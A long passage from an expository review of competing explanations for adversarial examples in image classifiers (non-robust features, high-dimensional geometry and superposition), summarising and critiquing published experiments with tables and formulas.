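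| Attack | Transfer | Right on clean images | Shifted label on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on each value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total length | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total length | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

In "Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too", Preetum Nakkiran made perturbations that fooled the target network over 98% of the time, yet a network trained on the perturbed images learned only their visible content. He concluded that standard attacks exploit patterns that help classify real images, but that many other perturbations fool a network without containing such patterns.

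In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They meant that fixing bugs will not be enough, because the useful patterns will remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, as one would expect if features cause transfer. That seems right, but their argument that networks prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones is weaker. It holds for their own data and for Nakkiran's standard attack with a limit on the total length of the change, but when the limit was on the change to each value, his network gave the shifted label more often than the right one.

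Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels, and Engstrom and colleagues accepted the example.

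Nakkiran's complaint about the definition is harder to answer. He calls the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, there is a second function that agrees with it on all real data but changes abruptly right next to that data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) makes a related point by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a robust feature. The result formally counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues replied that an attack would reverse only the useless part of such a feature, so a network trained on shifted labels could not have learned to classify clean images from it. The reply works, but it relies on the experiment, because the definition alone does not separate interesting patterns from artificial ones.

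### Could the labels have leaked?

In the version with random targets, a new network can still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack towards "cat" might raise it from −1 to −0.9, which no person would notice. Because the random labels have removed every other link between the feature and the label, a new network can learn from even this slight increase. Ilyas and colleagues report that *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that such leakage gives a small amount of test accuracy. Shifted labels prevent this problem, because the visible features then point firmly to the wrong class. The 43.7% with shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% with random targets.

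In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and the network still learned to classify the original test set. He sees the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. For example, if a mediocre network calls every picture with a green background a frog, a second network trained on its wrong labels still learns that green goes with frogs. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that the errors can carry useful information only if useful features caused them.

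The same response discusses a comment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who trained networks on only the high-frequency content of images. These networks also learned to classify, so isolating high frequencies, like adding small perturbations, can uncover patterns that look meaningless to people.

### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They trained networks on images filtered for robust or non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels: matching different crops of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned, as a fraction of what a network trained by the same method learns from ordinary images.

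On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust images kept at least 79% of the usual accuracy under every training method, while those trained on the non-robust images kept only 31% under the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained on non-robust images kept 65% when they learned from labels but only 7% when they learned by matching crops of images. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training.

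This test may be harsher than it looks, because a non-robust image clearly shows one thing and contains only a faint trace of another. A method trained without labels is likely to represent the clear content and miss the trace, so a low score may only mean that the trace is faint. The result also doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which mentions only the label. But it does limit the claim, because a feature's usefulness depends on the training objective as well as the data.

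Their second finding is stronger evidence against the non-robust-feature explanation. Networks trained on the robust-filtered images had a robust accuracy of only about 12% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Accuracy should have been higher if the filter had removed every non-robust feature and these features were the only problem. Li and colleagues infer that some of the vulnerability comes from the model rather than the data.

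### Sorting features from bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how many adversarial examples are bugs in Nakkiran's sense. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested each successful example on four more copies of the network, trained from different random starts. If the perturbation changes the copies' joint output about as much as substituting a clean image of the target class would, it has altered features that all the copies use. The table gives the share of examples that changed the joint output by less than a tenth as much as the clean image would. Sharpness-aware training, in the third column, seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

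| Limit per value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |

Both sides of the 2019 dispute were therefore right, but about attacks of different sizes. The smallest successful attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit quirks of that network, while nearly all attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 alter features it shares with other networks. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the quirks but left the shared features as fragile as before. Reversing those features took an average change of 0.013 per value with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

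This measure identifies features by whether a perturbation transfers, so it cannot also prove that features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues checked it another way, by applying random crops, small rotations and colour changes to the perturbed images. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time. Of the examples built not to transfer, the network classified 86% correctly again.

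They also have an answer to Li and colleagues. In their replication, a network trained on robust-filtered images had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network behind the filter. Over 90% of the successful attacks on it altered shared features, so the gap arose mainly because the non-robust features had come back, not because of bugs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that this could happen because some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are tied to the visible, robust ones. A picture of a dog's ear would then also contain the fragile patterns. With this explanation, the account survives the objection, but it also means that the first experiment separated the two kinds of feature less cleanly than its description implies.

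*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the second experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks trained only on perturbed, relabelled images reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The target labels were random, so leakage may have inflated these figures. The study also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 89% to 76% but raised it from 25% to 46% on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. On retinal scans, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 28% to 61%, though the pneumonia images were an exception to this pattern. Non-robust features may therefore contribute to some failures that involve no attacker, although the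 corruptions tested were artificial.

### From the data to the weights

The account explains transfer better than earlier theories, and it identifies a cause that researchers can change, with a measurable effect on robustness. It is much less useful for predicting which inputs fail, because both definitions are averages over all the data and don't measure how far a particular photograph is from an error. The comparison of five architectures predicts which networks are more easily fooled by perturbations made for another network, but not which ones better resist attacks designed for them.

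The account also does not explain how a network stores these features. A feature here can be any function of the image, and nobody found one by looking at weights. In both experiments, the researchers had to use a trained network to reveal the patterns, either by attacking it or by copying its activations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features.

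Engstrom and colleagues came closest to looking inside the network. They measured how far a small perturbation can move each layer's output, relative to the usual distance between the outputs for two different images. The first few layers of AlexNet and VGG, two older networks, were almost as stable as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the final answers of AlexNet and VGG were not much more robust than those of ordinary ResNets. Most of the fragility in AlexNet and VGG therefore arises in later layers. The measurement requires an attack on each layer, and it does not identify which weights are responsible.

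## Do adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional inputs?

Some explanations of adversarial examples start from the number of input dimensions, without considering the patterns in the data or the network's weights. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and distances in such a space behave differently from distances in two dimensions. If this geometry alone puts a misclassified input close to almost every image, any classifier that makes a few mistakes will be easy to fool.

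### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this idea on a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Every input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which. In the main experiment the spheres had 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million different points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers still found errors by moving points along their own sphere, which kept the right answer the same. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

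The cause is concentration of measure. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.045 when $n=500$. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and all its errors lie in a cap around the north pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must reach down to a height of only 0.10, which is close to almost every point. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer still, by a theorem from 1977. So whatever the classifier, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

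$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. Doubling the distance from 0.10 would mean cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.7 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the measured distances were all close to this limit.

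One of the designs, a network with a single hidden layer that squares its inputs, shows where the errors come from. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and the singular values $s_i$ of its weight matrix set the lengths of the axes. The network is perfect only if every axis ends between the two spheres, which requires the largest singular value to be no more than 1.3 times the smallest. The network met this condition when it had unlimited training data. With a million examples, more than 300 of the 500 axes had the wrong length, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. The errors in axis length cancel on a typical point, but an attacker can pick a point where they do not. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

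### From spheres to pictures

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for data on a sphere, whatever the shape of the boundary between classes, as long as each class takes up enough space. Photographs may not meet that condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions. It concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples.

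Using handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors to be about five times farther away than the network's are, so something about the network must account for the difference.

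A classifier can resist adversarial examples even on the spheres. Two points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one cluster and the outer points stay isolated. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a classifier based on such links is nearly perfect, even under attack and with a modest amount of training data. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits classifiers that make errors.

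### Tilted boundaries

The artificial errors were far from most digits because Gilmer and colleagues placed them along the direction in which digits vary most. When they used a direction with little variation, the errors covered only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 0.084. So where the boundary lies matters a great deal, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) had already argued in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

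Suppose the data have variance $v$ in one direction, which separates the classes, and a much smaller variance $v_z$ in another. A linear classifier's weight vector makes an angle $\theta$ with the first direction. If the data follow a bell curve in both directions, tilting the weights from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the answer on a share of the data equal to

$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{v_z/v}\;\tan\theta\right)\right]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}.$$

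With $v=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers, so it would barely affect test accuracy. But it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

Tanay and Griffin saw such tilting when they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. With a heavy penalty on large weights, the weight vector pointed almost straight from the average of one class to the average of the other. With a light penalty, the vector was nearly perpendicular to that line. The classifier then relied on directions in which digits vary little, and much smaller changes fooled it. In an extreme case, they rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction before training. The resulting classifier had 1.5% test error, but a change of about $10^{-18}$ could reverse its prediction.

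They also questioned whether dimension matters. When they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the change needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of them stayed at about 0.16 per pixel, although the number of dimensions had grown fiftyfold. This is good evidence that the number of pixels does not matter by itself, but weaker evidence about concentration of measure, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours' values and add few new directions in which the digits vary.

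Overfitting is a doubtful explanation for why deep networks tilt, though Tanay and Griffin suspected it was the cause and thought a suitable penalty might cure the tilt. The network on the spheres never trained on the same point twice and was still easy to fool. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relies heavily on a direction of low variance because that direction carries real information about the label. Tilting can therefore be the right solution to the ordinary training problem. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why the gradients of robust networks look more like images.

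### Dimples in the boundary

In the limiting case, the data do not vary at all in some directions. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stress how many directions lead off such a surface. A network can classify every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it, because no training images lie there.

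Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training could produce such a boundary. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the image surface and stays there. It then develops shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply off the surface. Later theorems on trained weights derive this steepness for data in a flat subspace. An attacker then needs only a short step off the surface to cross the boundary. The step looks like noise because it leads away from the surface rather than towards images of the other class.

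The model also gives another explanation for the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed, relabelled images. The perturbations push each image across the boundary. A new network first fits its boundary to the displaced images, then bends it back to match the new labels, and ends up with nearly the same boundary as the original network. Shamir and colleagues regard this explanation as compatible with non-robust features, which would correspond to directions off the surface. They leave open why perturbations transfer between networks.

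To test the model on real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They then restricted an attack to directions along the surface and measured how much larger the change to the image had to be. On CIFAR-10, the average size of the change rose from about 0.3 for an unrestricted attack to 1.87. The changes also became meaningful. For example, an aeroplane altered to be classified as a bird took on a bird's colouring and shorter wings. An attack restricted to directions off the surface needed changes hardly larger than those of an unrestricted attack.

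The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a difference would appear even if the network's score were roughly linear near an image. In that case, an attack confined to $k$ randomly chosen directions out of $n$ would have to be about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as an unrestricted one.

| Data | Surface dimensions $k$ | Input dimensions $n$ | Factor for random directions | Factor measured on the surface |
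|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the surface protected images better than a random choice of directions would. The directions off the surface seem dangerous mainly because there are so many of them, and there is little sign that networks are especially steep in those directions. The autoencoder was also a crude guide to the surface, since the average CIFAR-10 image lay 7.88 from its reconstruction, much farther than a successful attack needs to move an image.

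In 2019, Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples that stay on the surface. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli conclude from these examples, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), that leaving the surface cannot be the full explanation. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz's team regarded the examples as ordinary generalisation errors, which better training could remove. On the two spheres, where the surface is known exactly, the attack never left it. The errors it found were also ordinary in this sense, but so rare that 20 million test points contained none.

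### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the dimension that matters belongs neither to the input space nor to the data. It belongs to the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they name the perceptual manifold:

$$\text{PM}=\{\mathbf x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid\mathbf x)>0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values and $p(c\mid\mathbf x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. To draw a sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of the class, clipping any value that leaves the valid range. They stop when the probability passes the threshold, then repeat from new noise, up to a million times.

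They measure the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is $D$ if the samples vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one. It is the square of Langenberg's effective rank, applied to the covariance matrix of the samples instead of a weight matrix.

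| Network | Input dimensions | Network's samples | Natural images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP on small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP on full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so they accepted an image when its similarity to a caption reached 0.6, about twice what a photograph usually scores against a simple caption. As a control, they used a caption of meaningless letters. Its samples had about as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like noise. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, also showed a large gap, with at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs.

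Salvatore and colleagues then explain how a high dimension could cause adversarial examples. If the accepted set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, its expected squared distance from a random point is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of its radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions. For $D=3{,}072$, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

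That is a large drop, but a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of 7.1. The usual attack limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value, allows an image to move a distance of at most 1.74. For the ellipsoids, adding dimensions brings the set closer, but not as close as real adversarial examples are.

The account predicts that networks with lower-dimensional accepted sets should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random noise to the accepted set rose from near zero to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trends. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and their samples were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses.

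### Does the noise inflate the dimension?

Every sample begins as a different noise image, and this noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. $N$ images of pure noise in $D$ dimensions would have a participation ratio of about $D/(1+D/N)$, which is 3,063 for a million images. The ordinary network's samples gave about 3,060. For ImageNet-sized images, a million samples of pure noise would give about 131,000, and the figure for the ordinary ResNet-50 is "over 130,000".

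They match because a tiny change to the input is enough to change an ordinary network's answer, so the procedure stops almost where it began and leaves the noise almost unchanged. The high ratio is mostly a result of how little the noise had to change. The procedure also produces part of the relation between dimension and distance, since samples that move little keep the dimension of the noise, while samples that move far can lose it.

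Salvatore and colleagues checked whether starting from noise distorts the distances. They repeated the sampling for the class "truck", starting from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter but ranked the networks similarly. They did not check dimension this way. If they had, an ordinary network would probably have had a low ratio, because the changes would be tiny and most of the variation among the samples would still come from the photographs.

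The comparison with people has a related problem, because its figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, which are only a small part of what people would accept. If a network with continuous outputs gives an image a probability above 0.9, it also does so for every image close enough to it. The set of images it accepts therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The same is presumably true of the pictures a person would call a cat, since a faint change in any direction leaves a cat recognisable.

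The differences between networks are harder to dismiss, because all 18 started from the same kind of noise. In a robust network, the procedure has to replace most of the noise with structure before the network accepts the image, and sometimes that structure looks like the class. This tells us something about what robust networks respond to, but it does not show that a lower dimension makes them robust. Nearly all the robust networks had adversarial training, which could have lowered the dimension and raised the robustness separately. Dimension and robustness also don't vary together consistently. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. To establish a cause, someone would have to lower the dimension without adversarial training and measure whether robustness increases.

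### Changing the geometry inside the network

Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, did change geometry directly, though in the hidden layers and not the input space. They trained a network one layer at a time. Each layer minimised

$$\beta\,L_{\text{CE}}+\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss of a fixed random readout attached to the layer. The sum $d_F$ adds up squared distances between the activations of examples from different classes, and $d_B$ does the same for examples of the same class. The constant $\alpha$ sets the target ratio, so each layer learns to keep classes compact and apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the classification loss.

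The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and learned handwritten digits or small grey versions of CIFAR-10 images. They were about as accurate as networks trained in the usual way, and lost less accuracy under random noise and the fast gradient sign method. Readouts from deeper layers were more robust than readouts from the first layer.

Unlike the 18-network comparison, this experiment intervened on the geometry, but it changed the training procedure as well. The fast gradient sign method is also a weak attack that can fail for lack of a useful gradient. Without results for stronger attacks or a comparison with adversarial training, the experiment gives only modest support to the claim that the problem originates in geometry.

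### Why people are not fooled the same way

Perturbations that fool an ordinary network don't fool people looking at the same pictures, so high input dimension is not sufficient for vulnerability to them. Networks with identical inputs also differ in vulnerability, with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranging from 0% to about 75%. The artificial errors on digits show how a classifier's mistakes in a high-dimensional space can be far from most images, if they lie along directions in which the images vary a lot.

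The human brain may do something similar. Ren and colleagues cite recordings of neural activity in the visual cortex of mice, in which the variance of the $n$-th principal component shrinks as a power of $n$. A fast enough decline is associated with a smooth code, in which similar images produce similar activity. In their own networks, the variance declined slowly over the first components and then steeply. The resemblance is suggestive, but the recordings come from mice and are not direct evidence of how people respond to an attack.

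The comparison between networks and people is also uneven, because an attacker can use a network's gradient to design a perturbation for that network, while people only face perturbations designed for something else. Tanay and Griffin speculate that neural systems in general might have adversarial examples that are too improbable to meet by chance. They reply to anyone who worries about such examples in humans, "Go ahead, generate them!", but the usual method requires access to a brain's gradients.

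## Does storing more features than dimensions cause adversarial examples?

Networks with identical inputs differ so much in robustness that another proposal is that the geometry inside the network causes adversarial examples. A layer with 512 units has 512 dimensions, but an image may have many more properties worth recording. The layer can store them all if the directions it uses to represent them overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap.

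In this literature, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout. This definition is narrower than Ilyas and colleagues', which counts any function of the image as a feature. Superposition means storing more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a very small network. Its input $\mathbf x$ is a list of $n$ artificial features. Each one is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m<n$ numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

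$$\mathbf h=W\mathbf x,\qquad \mathbf x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top\mathbf h+\mathbf b)=\text{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf x+\mathbf b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbf b$ is a list of learned offsets. The column $\mathbf w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are the squared lengths of these directions, which are near 1 for features the network stores and near 0 for the others. The off-diagonal entries $\mathbf w_i^\top\mathbf w_j$ are the interference, the amount by which feature $j$ leaks into the reconstruction of feature $i$.

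The smallest example stores two features in one dimension, with $W=(1,-1)$. The hidden number is $x_1-x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0$, the network returns exactly 0.8 and 0. If $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0.5$, it returns 0.3 and 0, both wrong. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on only 0.25%. A network that stored only one of them would make errors on 5%. Superposition is therefore a good strategy for sparse features, which are zero on most inputs. Without the ReLU, superposition never helps, and the best network stores only the $m$ most important features.

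In larger versions, the directions formed regular patterns such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regularity was partly specific to their toy model.

### What rank limits

If $W$ has rank $r$, all its columns lie in a space of $r$ dimensions, and at most $r$ of them can be perpendicular to one another. Storing more features than that forces some to overlap. For $n$ directions of length one, the squared singular values of $W$ add up to $n$, and at most $r$ of them are above zero. It follows that the average squared overlap between two features is at least

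$$\frac{n-r}{r(n-1)},$$

and that the largest singular value is at least $\sqrt{n/r}$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.2 and the matrix stretches some input by a factor of at least 2.24.

Rank does not determine which features overlap, so rank alone cannot predict what an attack will do. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example of two rank-2 networks that each represent three classes in a plane. In both networks, the first two classes have perpendicular directions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The third class has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in the first network and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in the second. An attack that shifts the activations from the first class towards the second, along $(-1,1)$, leaves the third class's score unchanged in the first network and lowers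 it by $\sqrt2$ in the second.

### When overlap helps an attacker

Suppose that each class has a direction of length one, and that the network picks the class whose direction has the largest inner product with $\mathbf h$. Take an input whose activations are exactly $\mathbf w_1$, and let $c=\mathbf w_1^\top\mathbf w_2$. Class 1 leads class 2 by $1-c$. The lead shrinks fastest if the activations move along $\mathbf w_2-\mathbf w_1$, which has length $\sqrt{2-2c}$, so the distance to the boundary between the two classes is

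$$d=\frac{1-c}{\sqrt{2-2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

A positive overlap brings the boundary closer than it would be for perpendicular directions, while a negative overlap moves it farther away.

An attacker, though, changes the inputs rather than the activations. Suppose $n$ inputs feed $n$ directions spread evenly around a plane. The matrix that maps inputs to activations then stretches changes by up to $\sqrt{n/2}$, so the attacker can move the activations by $d$ with an input change of only $d/\sqrt{n/2}$.

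| Directions in a plane | Overlap with nearest | Distance in activations | Distance in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, perpendicular | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Three | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Four (two opposite pairs) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Five | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Seven | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Three features spread evenly in two dimensions are in superposition, but they are no easier to attack than two perpendicular ones. Each feature's score equals 1.5 times the difference between its input and the average of the three inputs, so the largest input always gets the highest score. The largest input also gets the highest score for any $m+1$ directions spread evenly in $m$ dimensions.

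With four directions, an attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at a value of 1. The attacker lowers it to 0.75 and raises its opposite to 0.25, then raises a third feature to 0.25 and lowers that feature's opposite to −0.25. The first and third scores are now tied, although feature 1 is still three times as large as any other. The attack adds up several small changes, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, but here some of them affect the answer only because unrelated features share a direction.

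### Evidence from toy networks and ResNet-18

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with changes a tenth as long as the average input. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled. This vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they estimated as $\|W\|_F^2/m$. They were reluctant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations without superposition already existed.

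Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the idea and offered four lines of evidence. The first is an argument that superposition could explain six facts about adversarial examples. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they alter many features whose only connection to the target class is that they overlap with it. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy because a network without superposition can store fewer features. These explanations are plausible, but they were fitted to facts already known.

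The second line of evidence comes from 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained them on data of varying sparsity, which changes the amount of superposition. Vulnerability to the attack that Elhage and colleagues used had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. Vulnerability to a gradient attack also rose with features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should by itself make a network less vulnerable, because fewer of its units are active and able to pass a change on.

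For the third, they reversed the experiment and trained toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition with adversarial training, but removing it completely required attacks with 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others, which agrees with the geometry of three directions in a plane.

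The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet-18, a real image classifier whose true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained them on four ImageNet networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against attacks of increasing size. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition and said they knew of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore much of the fine detail in an image. Its activations might then vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

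They also counted active features on 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the one-step attack. This is consistent with strong attacks working through many overlapping features. But any successful attack has to add evidence for a wrong class, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more features to describe unfamiliar activations, so the count doesn't show that interference caused the error.

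### Predicting the attack and its transfer

Stevinson and colleagues turned the toy model into a classifier. Each of $k$ classes has its own inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A matrix $W_e$ compresses all the inputs into $m$ numbers, and a second matrix, with one row $\mathbf w_c$ per class, turns these numbers into scores. Because the correct class depends only on the sums, they could recompute it after every attack and discard cases in which the attack had changed it.

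In this network, the most efficient perturbation for moving an input from class $s$ to class $t$ is

$$\boldsymbol\delta\propto W_e^\top(\mathbf w_t-\mathbf w_s).$$

The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with those given by this formula for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about zero. This agreement is only weak evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which a gradient attack would follow even if no features overlapped.

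Varying the number of classes and dimensions is a better test. The table gives robust accuracy under attacks of the same size.

| Network | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

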